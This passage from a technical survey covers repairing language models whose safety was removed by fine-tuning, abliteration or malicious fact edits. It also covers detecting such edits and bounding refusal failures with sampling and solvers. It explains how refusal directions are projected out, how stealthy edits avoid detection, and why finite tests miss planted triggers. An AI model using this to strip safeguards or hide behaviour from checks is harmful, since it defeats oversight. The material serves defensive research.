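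where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi_0$ is the model before this round of training, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function. The formula rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers, not for copying the preferred one. ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, adds a similar comparison to ordinary imitation.

The realignment data consisted of 950 examples, in 19 categories of harm, from a public dataset. DPO generally restored the most safety, but it was less successful against tampering by LoRA or QLoRA, and it noticeably reduced the Llama model's general ability. The other five methods performed about equally well on Llama models tampered with using LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or ORPO. Realignment worked less well with a second dataset of 500 examples in ten categories.

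Realignment sometimes made models less safe. This occasionally happened to Llama models after tampering with IA3 or DPO, two methods that had done little damage. It also happened to Gemma, which had stayed largely safe after every kind of tampering except ORPO. Realigning those largely safe versions of Gemma with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO increased the share of unsafe answers. Four of the six realignment methods partly restored safety in the version that ORPO had damaged.

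The training data probably explains this, because the preferred answer in these datasets is only safer than the rejected one and may not be a refusal. If a model already refuses firmly, imitating such answers could teach it to engage with the request instead. DPO is less prone to this problem because it learns from the comparison between the two answers. The one-example and ten-example repairs used clear refusals, which may also be why they worked so much better than 950 mixed examples. A repairer should therefore measure a model's safety first and skip the retraining if there is little to fix.

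In a logit lens test of Gemma on one harmful prompt, LoRA tampering left the refusal words in the later layers largely intact, while ORPO tampering replaced them with words related to the harmful answer from layer 30 of 42 onward. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result also suggests that some tampering does more than bypass refusal.

### Repeated tampering and repair

Different people may modify a public model in turn, so Rui Zhang and colleagues also put the Llama model through five consecutive rounds of tampering and realignment, using ORPO for both. Tampering became less effective with each round, producing fewer unsafe answers. Realignment also became less effective, so the repaired model gradually became less safe. Its general ability declined modestly.

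Each round merges new changes into the weights without removing the old ones, so traces of earlier rounds build up. Brief retraining can restore a model's refusals without returning its weights to their original values. This is another reason to reload a clean copy where possible.

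## Undoing direct edits to the weights

A direct edit is a calculated change to chosen matrices, so a repairer may be able to reverse it without retraining the model, and sometimes without having the original model. This depends mainly on whether the edit added something to the weights or erased something from them.

### Additions and erasures

The simplest addition is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column $u$ and one row $v^\top$:

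$$W' = W + uv^\top$$

Anyone who knows $u$ and $v$ can subtract their product from $W'$ to recover $W$. Without them, a repairer can look for traces of the edit in $W'$ using the singular value decomposition, which DG-Hard uses to split an update into patterns. If the addition is much stronger than anything in $W$, it will be close to the strongest pattern in $W'$, and deleting that pattern removes most of the edit. This method can't find an addition that is weak or spread over many patterns.

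Deleting a pattern also removes whatever the original matrix had in the same direction. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a column $(1, 2)$ to which an edit adds $(3, 0)$, giving $(4, 2)$. Subtracting the edit exactly restores $(1, 2)$. Someone who knows only that the edit was horizontal, and so deletes the whole horizontal part, gets $(0, 2)$.

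An erasure is worse. Suppose that an edit projects away the first row of a matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the first row had been $(7, -4)$, the result would be the same, so no calculation on $W'$ can recover it. More generally, projecting away a direction $r$ of length 1 gives

$$W' = (I - rr^\top)\,W$$

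and destroys $r^\top W$, which has one number per column. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this is 4,096 numbers out of 16.8 million. The loss is small, but it can matter a great deal. Many "uncensored" models come from an edit of this kind, called abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the weights.

Projecting a direction $r$ out of a weight matrix leaves a matrix $W'$ that cannot produce any output along $r$, so $r^\top W' = 0$. Several matrices that all lack the same direction would be a strong sign of tampering, though rounding and later training make this sign less clear. The repairer can therefore learn which direction is missing, but not what the weights along it were. With a reference model, the repairer can add back the missing part, $rr^\top W_{\text{ref}}$, which restores the matrix if nothing else has changed. Without one, the model has to learn the behavior again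 through new training.

A partial projection, $W' = W - \alpha\,rr^\top W$ with $\alpha$ below 1, only shrinks the row. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the first row in the example becomes $(1, 0.5)$, and doubling it restores the original. But the repairer has to know $\alpha$ and can't work it out from $W'$ alone. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the row must be multiplied by 100, which also multiplies any rounding error in it by 100.

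### Reversing a factual edit without knowing what it was

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests the favorable case, in which the edit is an addition. It studies knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model, for instance the answer to "The chancellor of Germany is". The main experiments use ROME, a method that adds a rank-one matrix to one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer. The repairer has the edited model and knows which matrix changed, but doesn't know the fact, the prompt or the original matrix. The reversal needs no training:

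1. Split the edited matrix into its patterns, $W' = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$, with the strongest first.
2. Delete the first $k$ patterns, which should contain most of the edit.
3. Put the remaining sum, $\sum_{i>k} s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$, back into the model.

In GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, the strongest pattern was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the edit was spread over several patterns, none with an average similarity above 0.37, so more patterns had to be deleted to undo it. Deleting one pattern restored the original answer for 87% of edits in GPT2-XL but only 5% in Llama 3.

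The table shows the best result for each model on 310 edits. An answer counts as restored if the next token matches the original model's.

| Model | Patterns deleted | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The two percentages don't add up to 100 because some of the reversed model's answers matched neither the original model's nor the edited model's. For example, the original GPT2-XL placed a highway in Georgia, the edited model placed it in Venezuela, and the reversed model placed it in Mexico.

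Other editing methods were harder to reverse. MEND, which uses a trained helper network to calculate the change, put almost all of its edit in the strongest pattern. Deleting that pattern removed nearly every edit but restored only 71% to 74% of the original answers. For MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, reversal reached at most 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit is designed to leave other knowledge undisturbed, so its edits don't stand out. Reversal reached 64% on Llama 3, but this required deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 patterns in each edited matrix.

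These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose $k$ by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which a real repairer wouldn't have. A poor choice can greatly weaken the repair. For MEND edits to GPT-J, deleting two patterns instead of one reduced the share of restored answers from 71% to 11%.

The side effects of reversing ROME edits were small. On the edited prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions fell from 6.0 to about 0.01 in GPT2-XL and from 10.1 to 0.6 in Llama 3, but only from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5. On six language and knowledge tests, reversed Llama 3 models did about as well as edited ones. This comparison covered only ROME edits reversed by deleting 15 patterns, so it provides little evidence about the effect of deleting half of a matrix's patterns to reverse AlphaEdit.

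### Why a later benchmark is more pessimistic

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of malicious knowledge editing, concludes that edits to the weights are "difficult to revert without access to original model states". The paper that reports a 94% success rate tested something different, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Mao and colleagues describe a reversal experiment on in-context edits, which put a false fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. They tried to cancel these edits with further prompting, which worked partly and unreliably. They also state a conclusion about edits to the weights, but they don't describe trying to delete patterns or anything similar. That conclusion is right about projections and reasonable for AlphaEdit, but it is too strong for ROME when the repairer knows which matrix to examine.

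The benchmark shows that recovering the edited answer is a narrow measure of success. After ROME edits to Llama 3, only 42% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. A reversal should also restore the answers that changed, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* doesn't measure this directly. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal the damage. In a separate test with five misinformation edits, the model's score on the BoolQ reading test fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%.

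### Detecting an edit first

Someone repairing a model of unknown origin doesn't know whether anyone has edited it or which matrix to examine. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) presents a detector that checks one fact at a time. It prompts the model for the fact in new words and records the last layer's activations and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. A simple classifier, trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, then uses these measurements to label the fact as edited or unedited. Edited facts are often detectable because the model is unusually confident about them.

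The error rates depend heavily on the editing method. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a trained helper network, but it can apply many edits at once. The ranges below cover two models and two collections of facts. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall, given that about half of the test facts were edited.

| Editing method | Edited facts missed | Unedited facts flagged |
|---|---|---|
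| ROME | 2–10% | 1–9% |
| MEMIT | 10–29% | 13–23% |
| MEND | 15–48% | 23–43% |
| MALMEN | 25–38% | 23–38% |

Even the lowest of these error rates would be a problem in practice, because most facts in a tampered model are unedited. If a repairer checked 1,000 facts and one was a ROME edit, the detector would raise about 14 false alarms at that rate.

The detector still worked on instruction-tuned versions of the models that provided its training data, so a repairer can edit a public base model, train the detector on it, and then examine someone else's version. But the repairer must know the editing method, and the study did not cover fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the detector on one collection of facts and tested it on another, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on MALMEN edits fell as low as 7%. Mao and colleagues also found that such detectors don't work well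 on editing methods they weren't trained on.

Another approach examines the weights instead of the answers, so it needs no list of suspect facts. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, ROME pushes most rows of the edited matrix in the same direction, which raises the average similarity between rows far above normal, in one case more than 175-fold. Llama 3 shows no such rise. A second test deletes between 0 and 15 patterns and counts the different continuations the model gives to unrelated text. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The averages for Llama 3 were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36.

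*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* also shows how to read the new answer from an edited matrix. The researchers made 600 edits, inserted each edited matrix into the model in turn, and trained another part of the model to output the new answer in response to five meaningless tokens. This method recovered the new answer for 91% to 99% of unseen ROME edits, depending on the model, but for less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits, which are also the hardest to reverse.

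None of these experiments tested for lost refusals. There is no reason to expect a detector built for edited facts to catch abliteration, which changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests. A few harmful prompts would reveal the loss of refusals, and checking the weights for the missing direction could help confirm that abliteration caused it.

### What refusal removal changes besides refusals

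Abliteration is supposed to remove refusals and leave the rest of the model alone. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (July 2026) tested this with a task unrelated to refusal. Models acted as a fund's research director and predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over a week. Each model made five predictions per stock for each of 18 weeks. The experiment compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with abliterated versions of each, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration couldn't change the predictions by releasing suppressed answers.

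| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the stock will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence (from 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.7 → 2.7 | 3.5 → 1.3 |

The increase in optimism is the most reliable result, since Fafuła hypothesized it in advance and it appeared in both rising and falling markets. The opposite changes in confidence suggest that the side effects of the same kind of edit depend on the model. None of the four models had any skill at picking stocks, so the edit changed their inclinations rather than their ability.

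Fafuła didn't try to restore the refusals, but the results show that such a repair could miss other changes to the model. If a repairer retrains an abliterated model on harmful requests paired with refusals, nothing in that data would correct the model's optimism about stocks, and a refusal test wouldn't reveal it. Adding back the missing part of each matrix from the original model should correct both the refusals and the optimism if the edit was a pure projection. The maker of the two abliterated models hasn't fully published the procedure, so it isn't certain that it was. The study covers only one task, in Polish, and the shifts may be larger or smaller in other tasks and languages.

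A tampered model may differ from the original in more than its weights. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded the run that used this template and repeated it with the original one. A repairer should check such files before attributing a problem to the weights, since changing the weights would not correct the files.

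### Language models as repairers

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a language model repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one feed-forward matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5, which has 27 billion weights, with very strong random noise. The damaged copy answered none of 200 math problems correctly, compared with 58.5% for the original. They then asked the original model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt. The model could run code on the copy's weights and test the copy up to 20 times, but couldn't train it.

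The model first found that the copy's internal signals grew enormously from layer to layer, and wrongly treated the earliest layers as the likely source. After several failed edits, it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median. In layer 30, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix exceeded 162 times. The model capped every weight at 15 times the median in that matrix and, as a precaution, in 19 others. This raised accuracy to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the layer 30 cap, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the precautionary caps had lowered it by 22 percentage points. Versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights all failed to repair their own damaged copies.

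The repair didn't recover the lost weights, since the capped values in the eight rows had no correlation with the originals. The model worked again because it didn't need those rows once the noise in them was weak. In an earlier check on 24 easy problems, filling the same rows with noise a tenth as strong had left accuracy about the same.

A language model may not be necessary for this kind of repair. Bolla and colleagues planted rank-one additions in two layers of several small models and had an outside language model choose which directions to delete. They compared its choices with those of a fixed rule and an automatic search given a similar number of attempts. The table shows accuracy at completing sentences with the right adjective, averaged over three runs.

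| Model | Original | Damaged | Language model | Fixed rule | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 75.0% | 2.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Pythia, 70M | 70.3% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 54.2% | 76.6% |

Of the three, only the language model did well every time. But a script that tried up to five preset repairs and kept the best came within about 1 point of the language model's score on all three models. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the deletion itself, rather than from clever choices about where to apply it.

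Bolla and colleagues measured how close each repair came to the original weights. LoRA training raised the damaged Qwen2.5 to 89.6% on the task, well above the original model's score, but left its weights 18% further from the original weights than they were after the damage. On 50 factual prompts, its predictions had a divergence of 2.4 from the original model's, compared with 0.006 after the direct repair. A high score on the repaired task is therefore poor evidence that a repair has restored the original model.

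Both experiments used faults that are much easier to repair than a malicious edit would be. The planted damage involved unusually large weights or one dominant direction, so simple statistics could find it. It also ruined most of the models' answers, so every test showed whether a repair was helping. Someone who plants a false fact or a secret trigger wants the model to pass ordinary tests, and a method like AlphaEdit avoids leaving a strong pattern. The repairer then has no outlier to find and no low score to improve. When Bolla and colleagues applied their deletions to three models with no planted fault, the number of correct answers out of 96 rose by one or two for Qwen2.5 but fell from 10 to between 5 and 8 for Pythia.

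Removing the fault was also enough in these experiments because the rest of the network could still perform the task. Abliteration, by contrast, removes something the model needs in order to refuse. With no noise to suppress or added pattern to delete, a repairer has to supply what is missing from a reference model or through training.

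## Proving or bounding how a repaired model behaves

Most repairs that work on chat models come without a proof, so someone has to check the repaired model. Anyone who has its weights can do this, whether the repair used a solver, a safety vector or a few minutes of retraining. Provable repairs need checking too, because their proofs usually cover only the listed inputs or, like WARP's certificates, small regions around them that contain almost no real text. A check applies only to the exact weights examined, so it no longer holds after further training.

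### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently from some distribution and the repaired model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of $p$ that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

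For $n = 3{,}000$, this gives a bound of about 0.1%. A tester who follows this procedure will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time.

If the model fails $x$ times, the Clopper–Pearson method, which Chaudhary and colleagues use in Lumos, gives the bound as the solution of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

One failure in 3,000 raises the upper bound to 0.16%, and three failures raise it to 0.26%.

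These guarantees are modest. A service that receives a million such prompts a day could have a failure rate just under 0.1% and still give almost 1,000 harmful answers a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The bound also covers only the chosen distribution, and the test prompts must be new to the repairer. If someone fixes the failures a test reveals and then reruns it, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because the repair was fitted to those prompts.

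According to Chaudhary and colleagues, statistical bounds like this are the strongest guarantees available for deployed models. They argue that analyzing the weights does not scale, loses too much precision and requires access that companies do not give. Stronger guarantees exist, but so far only for very small networks or for one prompt at a time.

### Proving that an edit removed a skill

Uddin and colleagues (October 2026) prove that an edit removes one skill from a network and preserves another. For a repaired chat model, the edit would need to remove the skill of giving harmful help and preserve that of answering harmless requests. The skills in their experiments are much simpler, such as adding two numbers or detecting whether a sequence has more opening than closing quotation marks. The proof depends on a program being able to compute the right answer, which is possible for these tasks.

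As described earlier, the removal claim is that $g_A(x) \le 0$ throughout the region where the network used to show skill A. Preservation takes two claims about the matching output for skill B: it must be positive throughout the region where the skill should be present, and zero or negative throughout the region where it should be absent. For piecewise linear networks, the proof works as follows:

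1. Convert every weight to an exact fraction and every ReLU to a choice between two linear cases.
2. Ask an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, for an input in the region that breaks the claim.
3. If no such input exists, the claim is true at every point in the region. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample.
4. Enlarge the region by $\varepsilon$ in every direction and repeat. The largest $\varepsilon$ at which the claim still holds is the certified radius.

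A claim that holds for a large region also holds for every smaller region inside it, so the researchers can find the radius by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Finding a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes at most 12 queries.

Language makes verification harder because the solver has to cover every possible sequence of tokens. Treating each token as a separate case took too long at every size the researchers tried, so they let each position hold any weighted mixture of the tokens' embeddings instead. These mixtures include every real sequence, so a proof for the mixtures also holds for real text. A counterexample, however, may be a mixture that matches no text, in which case the result is inconclusive.

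The solver also uses exact fractions, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Their results can differ by about $10^{-13}$ in these networks, so the proofs of the main claims include a margin of at least $10^{-9}$.

### Bound propagation for standard transformers

The SMT solver can't handle softmax or normalization, because they involve exponentials and division. For a standard transformer, Uddin and colleagues use bound propagation, which works like ProRepair's verifier but also bounds nonlinear functions such as these with straight lines. For example, a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1 never exceeds the line $(x+1)/2$. At $x = 0$, the line gives 0.5, while the ReLU outputs 0. The method never proves a false claim, but these gaps can accumulate across layers and keep it from proving a true one.

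To see how far each certified radius might be below the true radius, the researchers also ran an attack to find disturbances that break each claim. The true radius must lie between the certified radius and the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded.

| Network | Method | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden units | Exact solver | At least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
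| Simplified transformer, 8 units wide | Exact solver | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer, 64 units wide | Bound propagation | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

In the standard transformer, the attack broke the removal claim at a radius of 0.03 and the two preservation claims at 0.05 and 0.1, so the certified radii could be 3 to 10 times too small. In the simplified transformer, the preservation radius was 0.0344 before the edit. The edit preserved skill B but made it less robust to disturbances.

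The same solver can also check whether an output depends at all on a forbidden part of the input. It compares two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in that part and finds the largest possible difference between their outputs. In the simplified transformer this difference was exactly zero. In a small network whose skills shared many units, the edit brought the output below the threshold for showing the skill but reduced the difference only from 63 to 10, so the output still depended on the forbidden input. A chat model that only narrowly refuses a harmful request could be in a similar state.

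### How far these proofs reach

For a simplified transformer 8 units wide with six input tokens, the exact solver took 40 seconds to prove a claim about undisturbed inputs and 230 seconds when it allowed small disturbances. At widths of 12 and 16, it still proved the claim for undisturbed inputs but exceeded the five-minute limit with disturbances. For a 16-wide version with two attention heads and eight tokens, it exceeded the limit with or without disturbances. By comparison, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 is 4,096 units wide.

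The largest certified network is the standard transformer, which has two layers and is 64 units wide. Its certificate covers disturbances in 448 dimensions, about nine times as many as the exact solver could handle. But the disturbances are tiny. Replacing one token with its nearest neighbor moves the input by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. A certificate like this for the "make a forgery" question would not cover any other wording of it, even one that differs by a single token.

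### A tent between the test points

Proofs are very limited, but testing cannot always replace them. Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic black-box test can certify that a skill is gone. A black-box test looks only at a network's outputs, and a deterministic test always chooses the same inputs if it gets the same outputs. For any such test, the proof constructs a network that passes and still has the skill.

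Suppose that a test tries the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three ReLU units can create a narrow bump, called a tent, in the gap between 0.5 and 0.6:

$$\text{tent}(x) = \beta\big[\sigma(x-(c-w)) - 2\,\sigma(x-c) + \sigma(x-(c+w))\big]$$

With $c = 0.55$, $w = 0.04$ and $\beta = 50$, the tent is zero up to 0.51, rises to 2 at 0.55 and returns to zero at 0.59. It stays at zero beyond that point because the slopes of the three units (50, −100 and 50) sum to zero.

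The network's output for skill A has three parts: a main pathway that produces the skill, the tent, and a constant of −1, which is half the tent's height. The main pathway is strong enough to outweigh the constant, so the unedited network has the skill wherever it should. The edit then deletes the main pathway and leaves

$$g_A(x) = \text{tent}(x) - 1$$

The tent makes the output positive for inputs between 0.53 and 0.57, but the output is −1 at every test point, so the test wrongly shows that the skill is gone. Adding more test points doesn't solve the problem, because a narrower and steeper tent will fit between them. If skill B depends on a different input, the tent doesn't affect it, so the edit will pass even if a solver is used to prove that skill B is preserved.

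Choosing each test input based on earlier outputs doesn't help. If such a test approves a properly edited network after finitely many inputs, someone can add a tall, narrow tent to the network's function that is zero at all of those inputs. The new network gives the same outputs there, so the test proceeds identically and approves it too, even though the skill has returned. Any such test must therefore either approve some bad networks or never approve a good one.

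The theorem leaves two options. The first is to choose the tests at random. No tent is then certain to be missed, because nobody knows in advance where the points will fall. But if the skill survives in a share $\delta$ of the region, $m$ random points will all miss it with probability $(1-\delta)^m$. For a share of one in a million, 3,000 points will all miss with a probability of 99.7%. Random testing can therefore show that the surviving part is probably small, but it can't show that it is empty. The second option is to analyze the weights, where the tent is visible, as the solver does.

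The theorem is about continuous inputs, but a chat model receives a limited number of tokens, so a test could in principle try every prompt. However, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ ten-token prompts, so any practical test leaves many prompts untested.

### Skills that survived the tests

The earlier edit that passed 40,401 grid tests relied on a tent of this kind. The skill remained in a band 0.0006 wide, which the tests missed because it lay between grid points 0.002 apart.

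Such gaps can also arise by accident. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 ordinary networks with four or five inputs and edited each one to remove a skill. Three of the edits passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random tests and the checks on the preserved skill, but the solver found inputs where the removed skill was still present. The researchers then tried two million random points, and none fell in the regions where the skill remained. By the $3/n$ rule, those regions make up less than 0.00015% of the inputs. They found no such cases in another 160 networks with two or three inputs.

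An ordinary user is very unlikely to find a failure this rare by chance, but an attacker can search for one. A planted trigger is much like a rare failure that someone has created on purpose.

### Surgical edits and steering

Uddin and colleagues also compare two ways of removing a skill. A surgical edit switches off chosen units or cuts their connections to the output. Steering adds the same vector to the network's internal signals for every input. In a network with one hidden layer, the simplest kind of steering subtracts a dose $s$ from the input $z_j(x)$ of each unit in a set $C$. The result differs from switching those units off by a leftover term:

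$$g^{\text{steer}}(x) = g^{\text{off}}(x) + \sum_{j \in C} W_j\,\sigma\big(z_j(x) - s\big)$$

Here $W_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to the output. A large enough dose makes every term in the sum zero, so steering has exactly the same effect as the surgical edit. Below that dose, a higher dose isn't always better. For example, suppose three units always receive the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and their output weights are 4, −4 and 2, with a constant of −1. The output is 1 without steering, −1 at a dose of 1, and 1 again at a dose of 2. The skill disappears, comes back, and disappears for good at a dose of 2.5.

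People usually steer with the difference between the average signals for two sets of examples. This vector also affects units that other skills use. In a small network whose two skills used separate units, surgical edits left skill B's certified radius at 0.0996. Steering reduced it to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and 0.0656 at a dose of 16, and higher doses eventually broke skill B. In the simplified transformer, no dose both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

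Surgery's advantage depends on finding units that serve only the unwanted skill. The researchers found no such units in the standard transformer, so they blocked attention at certain positions instead. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace in chat models, which suggests that repairers may face the same problem there.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The networks in these proofs always give the same output for the same input. Chat services usually sample their answers at random, so a model may refuse a request many times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests that contained no manipulative wording. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model always picked the most likely token, and the share that produced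 at least one harmful answer across 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Top token only | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the AI judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as producing a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The judge's true error rate on Olmo's answers must be lower than that, but judges may make more mistakes on other models' answers, so some of the increase could come from judge errors.

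Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce it with importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe version of the model, $q$, and corrects for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x)}{q(a_i \mid x)}\,h(a_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model under test, $a_i$ is a sampled answer, and $h(a_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the less safe version gives it with probability 0.2. The answer should appear about 100 times in 500 samples from the less safe version, and each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the model's true probability. If we sampled 500 answers from the model under test instead, this one would probably not appear.

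The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it gives an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. If the less safe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the tested model does give, the estimate will usually be too low, with no warning. Even ordinary rewrites of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for "How do I make a forgery of my landlord's signature?" is only weak evidence that the probability is also low for the same request in other words.

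### BEAVER's search through possible answers

BEAVER, first published in December 2025, replaces the estimate with guaranteed limits. For one prompt, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define the quantity of interest as the total probability of all acceptable answers:

$$P = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\,\Phi(s), \qquad \mu(s) = \prod_{i} \pi(t_i \mid x,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The probability $\mu(s)$ of an answer $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_i$, and the oracle $\Phi(s)$ is 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Nobody can add up all possible answers, so BEAVER explores the likeliest ones first:

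1. It starts with an empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. It picks the unresolved sequence with the highest probability.
3. If that sequence is a complete answer, the oracle accepts or rejects it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds the longer sequences to the list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every unresolved sequence has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, or until it reaches a limit on the number of runs.

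The lower bound on $P$ is the total probability of the answers accepted so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those rejected so far. Both bounds are certain, apart from rounding, so the user can stop at any time.

In a toy example, a model answers a request to list files, and the oracle rejects any answer that contains certain dangerous commands. BEAVER first finds that 60% of answers begin with the correct command, 15% with a harmless one, 12% with one that deletes files and 5% with one that changes file permissions. With a tolerance of 8%, it stops after eight runs. By then it has accepted three complete answers with a total probability of 58% and rejected one with a probability of 9%, so the chance of an acceptable answer is between 58% and 91%. The remaining 33% is unresolved. If BEAVER could reject an answer as soon as either of the two dangerous commands appeared,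 it would need only five runs, and the upper bound would fall to 83%. This shortcut is valid only if no later words can make the answer acceptable.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods that extend one sequence per run, extending the most likely sequence first reaches a given tolerance in the fewest runs. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens, but it keeps the bounds valid by treating the dropped probability as unresolved.

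BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial services. Its oracle must be deterministic and depend only on the answer. The bounds apply to answers up to a maximum length, sampled randomly at the standard temperature unless the user specifies other settings.

### How tight BEAVER's bounds are

The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion weights and used 300 prompts per task, each with instructions that push the model to misbehave. Answers were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the toxicity task. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer, followed by the number of prompts in three groups. A prompt is "risky" if the model provably gives an unacceptable answer more than 10% of the time and "safe" if it provably does so at most 10% of the time. The rest are undecided.

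| Model | Privacy: bounds | Risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: bounds | Risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.3–51.7% | 153 / 147 / 0 | 68.4–90.8% | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.7–53.6% | 145 / 151 / 4 | 3.1–31.7% | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.0–51.3% | 162 / 86 / 52 | 0.4–39.4% | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.6–48.6% | 157 / 124 / 19 | 56.6–78.6% | 93 / 74 / 133 |
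| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.0–52.3% | 151 / 133 / 16 | 2.2–23.7% | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The bounds are very tight for privacy because the answer is an email address, so a few sequences account for most of the probability. They are much looser for toxicity, where an answer can continue in thousands of ways. Lowering the tolerance tightens the bounds, but each tenfold reduction took five to seven times as many runs. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap for Qwen3-4B on toxicity only from 27 to 18 percentage points.

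BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky toxicity prompts as a sampling method, with fewer than a quarter of the runs. But that sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it happens to draw, which is inefficient when answers vary a lot, and ordinary random testing would do much better. If 29 sampled answers contain no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 10%. At one run per token, 29 answers of 32 tokens take 928 runs. BEAVER averaged 538 runs on toxicity and 1,139 on a third task, writing secure code, so for a threshold as high as 10%, its main advantage over random testing is certainty rather than speed.

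Refusals are especially hard to certify as safe. In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to models that reason before they answer. When one model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified only 1 of 301 answers as safe, though it proved only 9 risky. A refusal can be worded in so many ways that each wording has a tiny probability, so most of the total probability stays unresolved. Anyone trying to certify a repaired model that refuses in varied language would have the same trouble.

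The bounds are tighter when sampling is less random. When Qwen3-4B always picks the most likely token, no prompt remains undecided. A service that fixes this setting can therefore get a clear result for each prompt, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose a different setting.

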